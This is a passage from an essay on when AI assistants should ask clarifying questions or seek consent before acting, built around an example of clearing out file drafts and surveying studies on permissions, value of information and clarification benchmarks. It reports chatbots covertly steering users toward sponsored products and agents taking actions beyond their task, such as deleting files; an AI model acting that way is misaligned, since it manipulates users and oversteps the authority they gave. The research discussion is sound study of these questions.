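Their distinction applies to the cover. Suppose the assistant replies, "I'll archive the old drafts, and the unused cover with them", and the user writes "fine". The user wasn't thinking about covers when they wrote the original message, so they didn't mean to include this one. But both can now treat the job as including the cover, and a user who changes their mind has to say so. If the assistant had archived the cover without mentioning it, the files would have ended up in the same places, but the user would not have agreed to it.

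### Could the assistant predict the decision?

The case against the first premise runs as follows:

1. Context can reveal a want only if the user already has it.
2. Users have not yet formed a want about some details of what they request.
3. What they would come to want can depend on how the matter comes up.

For those details, then, no amount of context settles what the assistant should do, and somebody has to decide.

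A defender can reply that most wants are stable. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked 75 conversations in which people wrote stories, poems or essays with a model, and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. That is good evidence that people tend to keep a want once they have formed it, but not that they had it at the start. The user with the folder also has stable wants, such as a tidy folder and no risk of the wrong cover reaching the printer. Those wants rule out leaving the cover beside the final files, but either archiving or deleting it would satisfy them. If the user wouldn't care which, the assistant can choose without harm, so many undecided details need no question.

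The defender can also say that the assistant only needs to predict what the user *would* decide. People sometimes misjudge their own preferences, which supports this reply. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people make 750 choices between situations in which they might want help with drafting. Participants said that urgency mattered most, but it had no bearing on their choices, which depended heavily on the effort of writing. Predictions from their behaviour were right 61.3% of the time, slightly more often than predictions from their stated reasons, at 57.7%.

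Prediction works if the user would give the same answer however the question came up. But a hurried user might say yes to both "Shall I delete the leftover cover?" and "Shall I keep the other cover in case there's a second edition?" An assistant that knew this could get either answer by choosing its words, and it still wouldn't know which one to act on. A defender of prediction might specify fair conditions, in which the user sees both options and has time to think. That would remove some of the conflicts, perhaps most. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's 14 gamblers had time, reminders and money at stake, and 11 of them still reversed their preferences.

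### Predicted agreement and actual agreement

Suppose the assistant knows for certain that the user would agree to delete the cover. According to the fourth premise, a correct guess is all the user needs, so the assistant can delete it without asking.

Medical law distinguishes a patient's actual consent from her likely consent. In *Mohr v. Williams*, a 1905 Minnesota case, a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that ear instead. The operation went well, but the court held that he had needed her consent. She might well have agreed if he had asked, but his confidence that she would was only evidence about a decision she had not yet made.

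Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent in an emergency, and relatives choose for patients who are too ill to choose for themselves. Both practices exist because the patient cannot answer in time. A user who is away from the keyboard can usually answer in time if the assistant waits.

Delegated authority has similar limits. Under a power of attorney, a document that lets one person manage another's affairs, a daughter might pay her father's bills and sell his car. In many American states, she cannot give his money away unless the document expressly allows gifts. Knowing that he would gladly help a neighbour does not authorize her to give the neighbour his money.

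When the assistant asks for agreement, the user learns what is about to happen and can refuse or add a condition, such as sending the designer a copy first. If the assistant acts on its prediction instead, the user loses that chance even when the prediction is right.

Assistants don't need explicit consent for every step. By asking an assistant to clear out old drafts, a person also allows it to open the folder and read the file dates. The fourth premise fails only for acts that the request doesn't cover, and it is at best unclear whether "drafts" includes the cover.

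Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various invented situations, and built a system to predict their answers. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was confident, which still means about one error in 18 confident predictions. Even a perfect system would have authority to make these decisions only if the user had given it that authority, for example by switching it on knowing what it would decide. The user gives no such authority if a company switches the system on without telling them.

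### Permission in advance

Users can also give permission through standing instructions, such as "After every release, archive the superseded drafts." These greatly reduce the need for questions, but it can be hard to work out which acts an instruction covers.

| What the assistant might do after the next release | Does the instruction permit it? |
|---|---|
| Archive a superseded draft with an unusual file name | Yes |
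| Archive the rejected cover | Unclear, because the user was thinking of text |
| Permanently delete the drafts to save space | No, because the user asked for something reversible |
| Archive the draft promised to the colleague | The wording covers it, but the user might make an exception if the colleague still needs it in the folder |
| Archive a teammate's drafts in a subfolder | Not if the teammate has the right to decide |

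A standing instruction permits the kind of act the user had in mind, in circumstances much like those the user expected. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, an assistant may have technical permission to delete any file in a folder when the user has asked it only to archive some of them. The study also recommends keeping the limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

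A sensible permission can have bad results when plans change. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a user asks an agent to book a restaurant, and the agent gives the user's address to the first booking provider. The booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant, which the user might have preferred anyway, but the first provider already has the address. Asking for consent at every step would encourage users to click through without reading, as they do with cookie banners.

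People seem reluctant to decide in advance what an assistant may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people set rules for an assistant and then supervise it through a simulated day. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", including 29 of the 35 on deletion, and only 10 were "allow".

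The assistant then attempted seven actions that went beyond its task. When participants' rules required it to ask them first, they approved 67% of these actions, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules and were asked about every action. For permanently deleting an old work timesheet, the figures were 59% and 35%. The comparison is rough, because people with rules were asked only about actions they had marked "ask", and Yan recruited some of these people after the initial random assignment. It is also debatable whether the approvals were failures. Yan judged the actions against the original task, but someone who understands a prompt and agrees to it has given permission for something new. Participants may not have thought about what they were approving, though, because nothing real was at stake.

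### Drafts and previews

A user who hasn't decided what they want may be unable to answer a question about it. Kim and colleagues describe someone who asks an AI assistant for a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the result too neutral. The assistant asks what tone they would like, and they don't know. They find a highly emotional version "too much" and a toned-down one too distant. They realise only after several more attempts that they want an essay that is restrained but still revealing.

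Kim and colleagues trained models to offer options when a user seems unsure and to refine a single version once the user's wants are clearer. In tests with simulated users, this usually helped more than asking clarifying questions. The evidence from real people is weaker. Of the participants who wrote with the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. If the 75 participants were split evenly among the three models tested, the difference is one person.

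People can't form a view on some details until they are explained. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Every participant had at least one question they could not answer without examples or an explanation. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Some may have answered only because the researchers asked again, so these preferences might not have lasted.

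Past behaviour was a poor substitute in the same study. Saracay and colleagues had models advise simulated shoppers, each based on a real customer's purchases or ratings. When two of the models also had the customer's history, shoppers picked the right item less often in all six comparisons. Replacing one model's descriptions of example items with complete ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46%. The simulation partly guarantees that improvement, because its shoppers can judge a feature only after the assistant has brought it up in the right way. It also gives every shopper a fixed target item, so it tests how to uncover existing wants more than how people form them.

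For the folder, the assistant could preview two options side by side, one with the cover in the archive and one with it left among the final files. Seeing the two covers together might remind the user that the paperback still needs one. If the assistant then waits for a reply, the user can also grant or refuse permission.

### When the suggestion creates the want

Kim and colleagues treat wants as latent, so their model can only bring out what the user was already inclined towards. They acknowledge that users may start with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. They also cite research on fixation, in which people shown a polished result struggle to think of anything different.

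In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how large that influence can be. They let 2,012 people choose an e-book and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
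| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they suited the readers no better than the rest, so the large increase must have come from persuasion. Yet people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points. A user's satisfaction with a choice is therefore poor evidence that they already wanted it before the assistant suggested it. Order alone made little difference, which suggests that a plainly worded preview is much safer than a sales pitch.

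Suggestions can influence people who never accept them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty, some of them with a biased autocomplete. The stated views of those who had the autocomplete moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, even among people who rejected every suggestion. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), one participant read each suggestion in full for the first few sentences, then began pressing tab before reading to the end.

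Even the person being helped can find it hard to tell help from influence. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI version. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The AI version may have put into words what they already thought, or they may have adopted a view it expressed more fluently.

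Mor Naaman, who led the autocomplete research, writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help. The user with the folder could do the same for the book's text, but has no thoughts yet about the cover. The assistant has to bring up the cover, and it will influence the user's decision less if it shows both options and describes them equally well before recommending either.

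## When a question is worth its cost

The user could answer a question about the alternative cover in a few seconds. But the assistant could ask many other questions about the folder, such as whether a draft that somebody reopened last week counts as old, and what to call the archive. If it asked them all, the user would end up doing much of the work they wanted to hand over. To choose which to ask, the assistant has to weigh the effort of answering each question against the mistake it might prevent.

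### How sure is sure enough

People face a similar choice in conversation. They check more when their purpose requires more certainty that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan call the required level of shared certainty the grounding criterion. Callers to British directory enquiries needed every digit of a telephone number, and they repeated the number back over 70% of the time. In another recorded exchange, a man gives his address as 49 Skipton Place, hears "Forty-one" in reply and immediately corrects it. A friend listening to a story about Skipton Place probably wouldn't check the house number.

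Two partners can also set different criteria for when something has been understood. A five-year-old may think he understands how to work a machine while his father still has doubts and keeps testing him. Similarly, an assistant that knows a deletion is permanent has reason to be stricter than a user who assumes deleted files go to the trash.

The students who matched tangram figures tried to keep their combined work low, a tendency that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call the principle of *least collaborative effort*. How much work an exchange takes depends on the medium. On the telephone, a listener can say "okay" without extra work, but typing it may interrupt the other person. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs that change with the medium.

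| Cost | Who pays | Example when an assistant asks about the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Speaker | The user works out how to describe the drafts to keep |
| Production | Speaker | The user types the answer |
| Reception | Listener | The user reads the question |
| Understanding | Listener | The user works out what "superseded versions" covers |
| Start-up | Both | A notification pulls the user out of other work |
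| Delay | Both | The job waits while the user words a careful answer |
| Asynchrony | Both | The user's "yes" arrives after the assistant has asked something else |
| Speaker change | Both | Each extra question needs another message and another reply |
| Display | Both | The assistant describes a cover in words because it cannot point to it |
| Fault | Both | A badly worded question leads to the wrong deletion |
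| Repair | Both | The user restores the files and explains the mistake |

A language model can read and write with very little effort, so when an assistant asks a question, nearly all of this effort falls on the user. How much effort it takes depends on when the assistant asks. While the user is still looking at the chat, starting the exchange takes almost no effort. An hour later, the exchange is more like email, where Clark and Brennan expect people to avoid relying on others to repair misunderstandings because doing so takes so much more effort. An assistant can therefore save the user effort by looking through the folder straight away and asking before the user leaves.

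### A rule for asking

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best reading of the request is right, *L* the loss if it acts on that reading and is wrong, and *c* the cost of a question that settles the matter. Acting loses (1 − *p*) × *L* on average and asking loses *c*, so the assistant should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the assistant measures losses in hours of the user's time. A question takes 0.05 hours, or three minutes, mostly because of the interruption. As in the earlier example, the most likely meaning of "clear out" is deletion, with a probability of 0.8. If the user wanted the drafts archived instead, restoring them from the trash takes 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, but rewriting what was lost after a permanent deletion takes five hours.

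| Situation | *p* | *L* | Expected loss from deleting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user can undo the deletion | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Delete |
| The deletion is permanent | 0.8 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Ask |
| The deletion is permanent, but the assistant has fuller records | 0.98 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Ask |

Fuller records reduce the expected loss by nine-tenths, but the assistant should still ask. By the same rule, it should act without asking only when *p* is at least 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 0.99 for the permanent deletion and 0.75 for the deletion the user can undo. An assistant that asked whenever it was less than 90% sure would get two of the three cases wrong, because it would ask unnecessarily about files in the trash and, once it had the fuller records, permanently delete drafts without asking.

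More context might raise *p* above 0.99 and make asking unnecessary when the user has followed a habit many times. But Wu and colleagues' system for predicting people's data-sharing decisions was right only 94.4% of the time when it was confident. The assistant also has to estimate *p* from imperfect evidence. If it estimates *p* at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.9, it will delete the drafts, with an expected loss of half an hour.

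### Acts that the user can reverse

The assistant could also archive the drafts without asking. If the user wanted them deleted, they lose three minutes deleting them from the archive. At *p* = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, which is slightly less than the loss from asking and far less than the expected loss from permanent deletion. The expected loss from archiving is *p* × 0.05, so with these numbers it never exceeds the loss from asking. Permanent deletion is the better choice only when *p* is slightly above 0.99 or higher.

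Archiving also protects the draft that the user promised to a colleague, even though the assistant doesn't know about the promise. Asking a question protects it less reliably. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about silence, that about 5% of such requests have an exception the user hasn't mentioned, and that "Do you want to keep any of them?" reminds half of those users. Asking before a permanent deletion then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.125 hours, so the question is worth asking. But the other half still lose a draft that archiving would have saved.

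Many acts have no such safe version. Nobody can unsend an email to a printer or recover a non-refundable fare, and moving a file can break a link that somebody else relies on. The rule also counts hours but leaves out permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes permission in a broader calculation, in which an answer can be valuable by changing what the assistant believes, what the user has authorised it to do, or how good its options are. An answer that changes none of these has no value as information. So asking can be worthwhile even when the assistant is certain the user will agree, because it still needs the user's authorisation.

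### The value of information

The simple rule assumes that the assistant has one best reading of the request and that asking a question will settle what the user wants. Decision theorists worked out a more general version in the 1960s, and researchers have long applied similar reasoning to software assistants. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz recommends using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties while taking into account the burden of that dialogue, and he illustrates this and his other principles with LookOut, a system for scheduling meetings.

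Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the calculation for language-model assistants as follows. Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the user has intent θ, and *U*(θ, *a*) how good action *a* would be for a user with that intent. The best the assistant can expect without asking is

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ Σ_θ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).

A question *q* may bring any of several answers *y*, each of which would change the probabilities from *b* to *b*_y. The value of information is the expected improvement:

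VoI(*q*) = Σ_y *P*(*y* | *q*, *b*) *V*(*b*_y) − *V*(*b*).

The assistant asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, or acts if no question is worth its cost. In the drafts example, archiving is the best action without an answer, so *V*(*b*) = −0.04. After an answer, the assistant does what the user wants and loses nothing. The question is therefore worth 0.04, less than its cost of 0.05. An assistant that didn't consider archiving until the user mentioned it would value the question at 1.00, 25 times too high.

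Dong and colleagues tested their method for deciding when to ask in a guessing game where naming an animal was worth 1 point, diagnosing an illness was worth 10, and every question deducted the same amount. The method kept asking for longer about illnesses. Across all their tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But when each question in the guessing game deducted 0.20 points, the method scored −0.96 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while never asking would have scored 0. The model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

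Reducing uncertainty is a different goal from improving the result, and it can lead to useless questions. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer Wednesday or Thursday for the job, and either day is equally good for Friday's release. Asking about the day would remove one bit of uncertainty, while asking whether to delete or archive would remove only 0.72 bits, because the assistant is already 80% sure of that answer. An assistant that tried to remove as much uncertainty as possible would ask about the day, even though the answer could not improve the result.

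*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a test that can detect this mistake. It turns each decision into an optimisation problem, so a computer can calculate how much worse the assistant's plan could be if a fact stayed hidden. Some hidden facts make no difference to the best plan, so an assistant gains nothing by asking about them.

### How REVOIR decides

In ordinary conversation, nobody can list every possible intent in advance or look up how good each action would be. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model to estimate both. One of their examples is the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or a remake. Their method, REVOIR, works like this:

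1. The model suggests five possible intents and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each intent. The average score, weighted by the probabilities, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines what a user with each intent would reply, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that. After subtracting the cost of the question and reply, REVOIR has the value of asking.
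4. If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a second attempt to the value of acting, minus the cost of the correction.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise answers. After each reply, it starts again.

The penalty depends on length. In the main tests, the assistant could write up to 100 words per message and the user up to 50 without penalty. Above those limits, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit, which equals the value of a perfect answer.

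Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous factual questions, with a separate language model both playing the user and scoring the final answers from 0 to 1. They also built a version that used the same steps but valued questions only for reducing uncertainty. These are the results with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the assistant's first answer was final:

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
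|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.80 | 0.54 |
| Reduce uncertainty, shortest word limits | 1.96 | 0.53 |
| Reduce uncertainty, longest word limits | 9.06 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR, shortest word limits | 1.94 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR, longest word limits | 5.57 | 0.55 |
| Answer after seeing the correct answer | 0 | 0.62 |

The methods that asked questions scored similarly, so REVOIR's main advantage was that it needed fewer questions. With the longest word limits, the version that reduced uncertainty asked over 60% more questions than REVOIR and still scored lower, because it kept asking after the answers had stopped improving. One alternative scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.56, by generating 20 responses at every turn and choosing among them, but it used more than three times as much text.

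Sometimes an assistant can avoid asking by answering several interpretations of a question at once. With some reasoning enabled, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite named the Santas in five versions of the story, and its immediate answers scored better than any of the methods that asked. This works when the user can easily skip the extra answers, as with four unwanted names, but not when the interpretations require incompatible actions, such as deleting a file and keeping it.

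The advantage was larger in simulated kitchens, where an assistant had to prepare meals for people with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. These results are for simulated users whose preferences had not been used as examples:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
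| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Plan with all the preferences known | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR did about as well as constant questioning with a tenth of the questions. It did better than constant questioning only when it had the examples, so the advantage probably came from information about what people tend to want. The way it tracked preferences also mattered a lot. The 49.5% result fell to 33.0% when it judged whole sets of preferences together instead of one at a time.

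REVOIR values each question as if the assistant will act right after the reply, so it undervalues questions that lead to a useful follow-up. For example, "Has anybody outside the team asked for an old draft?" would not tell the assistant which draft to keep, but a "yes" would make it worth asking "Which one?" REVOIR also assigns no value to asking about a promise unless its list of possible intents includes one.

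All the users in these tests were simulated, and they knew from the start what they meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a user who sometimes replied "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR still did well. That tested how it handles inattention, but a user who has never thought about the cover might give a thoughtful answer that depends on how the assistant words the question.

### How many questions people answer

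The calculations treat the cost of a question as known, but an assistant can't observe it directly. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 people chose when to stop answering an assistant's questions. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt for an image generator to recreate it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time. Participants answered a median of three per round.

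Each person spent half of the rounds working with an ordinary model and half with a version trained to ask about details that mattered.

| Average per round | Ordinary model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between the assistant's description and a full description of the photograph | 0.018 | 0.035 |

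With the trained model, people answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got better results, even though they read and wrote more. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of the burden on the user. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. The longer questions may also have tired them, though one might then expect worse results.

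These participants were probably more patient than someone hurrying to clear out a folder, because they were paid and expected a bonus for good results. They could also look at the photograph at any time to check any detail the assistant asked about.

People also seem happy to answer a couple of easy, relevant questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions, each with two possible answers. Only 17% of this group agreed that answering took extra effort. The group's average satisfaction was 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who were asked nothing. The researchers had screened the questions for relevance, so the result is weak evidence about how people react to poor ones.

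### When the user can correct the result

If users will point out mistakes, an assistant can sometimes skip the question and let them correct its first attempt. REVOIR takes this into account. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared how it behaved when its first answer was final and when the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong.

| Method | Questions when the first answer is final | Questions when the user can correct it | Corrections | Questions and corrections together |
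|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, shortest word limits | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| REVOIR, longest word limits | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |
| Reduce uncertainty, shortest word limits | 1.96 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 3.63 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when it could rely on corrections, while the other two methods asked more. With the longest word limits, the user's total number of interventions also fell, from 5.57 to 3.85. With the shortest, it rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24, even though the user answered fewer questions. In both cases, the final answers were slightly better.

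Real people may correct an assistant less than the simulated user did. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to judge conversations from the user's point of view, and these judges would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of the rejected answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness when they planted mistakes in their assistant's recommendations. Each mistake broke a requirement that participants could see on the screen. Participants whose assistant had asked nothing responded to only 38% of the faulty recommendations with a request that named the mistake, and they accepted 39% unchanged.

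Questions made people less careful. Those who had answered two questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged. They missed more mistakes when these concerned something the assistant had asked about. In one task, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It followed the answer but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the user needed it within one. Zheng and colleagues can't tell how much of this effect came from being asked and how much from getting a recommendation tailored to the answer. Either way, an assistant that has just asked about something should check that part of its work more carefully, because the user probably won't check it closely.

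These figures weaken the case for deleting drafts that the user can restore. The 12-minute loss assumed that the user would notice the mistake. Suppose the trash empties after 30 days, and let *k* be the probability that the user notices in time. The expected loss from deleting is then

(1 − *p*) × (0.2*k* + 5(1 − *k*)).

At *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.38, this comes to about 0.64 hours, nearly 13 times the time lost by asking. Deleting would be the better choice only if the user caught about 99% of such mistakes in time. People may well look after their own files better than they check requirements in an experiment, but 99% is a lot to expect of someone who hands over a job to avoid thinking about it. If the assistant instead archives the files and says where it put them, the user has no such deadline and can still find the promised draft months later, when the colleague asks for it.

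## How often AI assistants ask, and what training changes

An assistant that weighed each question against the mistake it might prevent would ask before most permanent deletions, but rarely before actions the user can easily undo. In chat logs, assistants appear to have asked very little, whatever the request. This is partly because of how developers train them, and different training can make them ask better questions.

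### Questions and corrections in chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations from two services that ran on OpenAI models with MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person played the assistant. The services were Bing Chat and WildChat; WildChat gave people free access in return for their logs. A language model labelled each turn, and its labels matched the researchers' own reasonably well.

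| Share of turns | AI assistant | Person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords an earlier request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper may have swapped the figures for correcting and rewording. It reports that 10.7% of WildChat sessions were restarts, in which a user came back within half an hour to correct or reword an earlier request, and describes this rate as higher than the rate of repair. Whether or not they were swapped, the figures for correcting and rewording add up to 23% with AI assistants and 7% with people.

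The human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so a low rate alone does not prove a fault. But Shaikh and colleagues defined clarification narrowly. They counted questions that seek additional information as follow-ups, and their annotators often disagreed about which was which. If a travel agent asks "What day do you want to leave?", most people would call that a clarifying question, but it might well count as a follow-up here. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants, so the human assistants asked a good deal more than the 2% figure implies.

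AI assistants often gave a longer answer where a person might have asked a question. Someone who requests a story might get both a plan for writing one and an example story. This can make a question unnecessary if one of the extras is what the user wanted, but the user has to find it. The difference in corrections is harder to interpret because the MultiWOZ users had narrower tasks, which left less room for misunderstanding.

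Users were also more likely to correct, reword or restart a request if they had just done so. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages were of this kind, but after one such message, the chance that the next would be another was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that early failures lead to later ones. But some requests are harder than others, which would produce the same pattern even if no failure caused the next.

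### Requests that seem to need a question

Asking rarely would make sense if most requests were clear. Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, to test assistants on requests that may be unclear. They trained a small model to predict, from a user's message alone, what kind of message the user would send next, then picked the messages for which its predictions were correct and most confident.

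Some of the chosen messages, such as "I need to remove a heart", typically led to a correction. A second group led to attempts to clear something up, and a third to follow-up requests. The rest, such as a precise request to convert one data type to another in the programming language Rust, needed nothing further. A model passes if it asks for clarification in the first two cases, asks a follow-up question in the third and simply answers in the fourth.

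Among the ready-made models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 27%, GPT-4o and o3-mini scored 25%, and the average was 23%. Choosing at random among the three kinds of reply would score 33%. The models were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on 2% of the rest. If the four groups are about the same size, a model that never asked would score 25%, so these scores reflect little more than how rarely the models asked.

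The RIFTS results do not show that users would have welcomed a question each time. For example, a list of common causes is a useful reply to the RIFTS message "What causes tailbone pain?", but the test counts it as a failure. The predictions behind the test were also weak. The model that made them scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although Shaikh and colleagues kept only its best cases.

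They also used a model of the same kind to decide when to add an instruction to ask. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54%. Some of that gain comes from using similar predictions to choose the test messages and to trigger the questions. Still, a model this small could evidently ask when told to, so a lack of ability probably does not explain why the others did not ask.

All these models are now well out of date. More reasoning may not help. The o3-mini model reasons before it answers but did no better than GPT-4o, and in REVOIR's tests, more reasoning effort led to fewer questions.

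### Less checking when the work is out of sight

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a slightly later model, GPT-4.1, on a joint puzzle with 40 people. One partner saw a target pattern of four blocks and gave instructions. The other had 24 pieces, many of them alike, and had to build it. After a practice round, each pair did four puzzles that reused the same pieces. In half the pairs, the partner giving instructions received snapshots of the other's progress.

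Poelitz and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1 built the pattern for a person who could not see its work, both of them asked and corrected less than pairs with snapshots did. In earlier experiments, people who could not see each other's work made up for it with more description and more questions. Pairs without snapshots also completed fewer puzzles correctly, and neither group became more accurate with practice.

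The transcripts suggest why people stopped trying. One participant asked the model "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see their progress, then moved on to the next instruction. Another told it to rotate a certain piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Some people adapted by using the model's ID numbers for the pieces, with instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0".

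A user who asks an assistant to delete files is usually in the same position as the people without snapshots, who could read what the assistant reported but couldn't watch the folder change. The experiment had only ten people for each combination of role and view, and a newer model or a different prompt might do better. But the experiment shows that a conversation can be going badly even when it contains few questions and corrections.

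### What single replies teach

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) investigated whether training explains why models rarely ask questions even though they can. They took conversations between people, including language lessons and emotional support chats, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each message from the teacher or supporter, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement.

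Developers usually train a chat model first to imitate good replies and then to produce the replies that raters prefer. The second stage is called *preference optimisation*. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that imitation did not improve matters and that preference optimisation made them worse. These are their results for emotional support:

| Who wrote the supporter's messages | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions |
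|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5, instruct version | 29.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5, chat version | 10.8% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, chat version with a prompt meant to help | 42.3% | 1.2% |
| Mistral after imitation | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after preference optimisation | 16.0% | 0.9% |

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions after preference training, but the margins of error overlap, and it asked too few clarifying questions to compare. The two versions of GPT-3.5 differ much more in how often they ask, but they may also differ in ways other than preference training. The prompt made the chat version ask more follow-up questions than people did, but often at different points.

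There is, however, a good theoretical reason to expect the effect. A rater who compares two replies usually judges them without seeing what would happen next. Suppose that 80% of people who write "clear out the old drafts" want deletion, and that each rater compares a reply that deletes the files with one that asks. Raters who wanted deletion prefer the first reply and the others prefer the question, so deleting wins 80% of the comparisons.

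A model trained to win such comparisons would stop asking once its best guess was more likely right than wrong, because the comparisons measure how often a guess disappoints someone but not how much damage it does. But when the deletion was permanent and a mistake wasted five hours, the assistant had to be 99% sure before acting without asking.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* suggests an even earlier cause. Models tend to follow instructions before anyone trains them to, probably because the text they learn from contains so many instructions and answers.

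Raters can judge a question more fairly once someone has answered it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) applies this idea by simulating users who mean different things by the same words. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, the method favours the question whose answers best help the model recover each user's meaning. In the drafts example, guessing satisfies 80% of users, while asking first and then taking the right action satisfies all of them. Models trained this way answered ambiguous questions better than models trained on ratings of single replies, and they could learn when to ask. But comparing only final answers would make every useful question look worthwhile, so training also needs to account for the user's effort.

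### The limits of learning from transcripts

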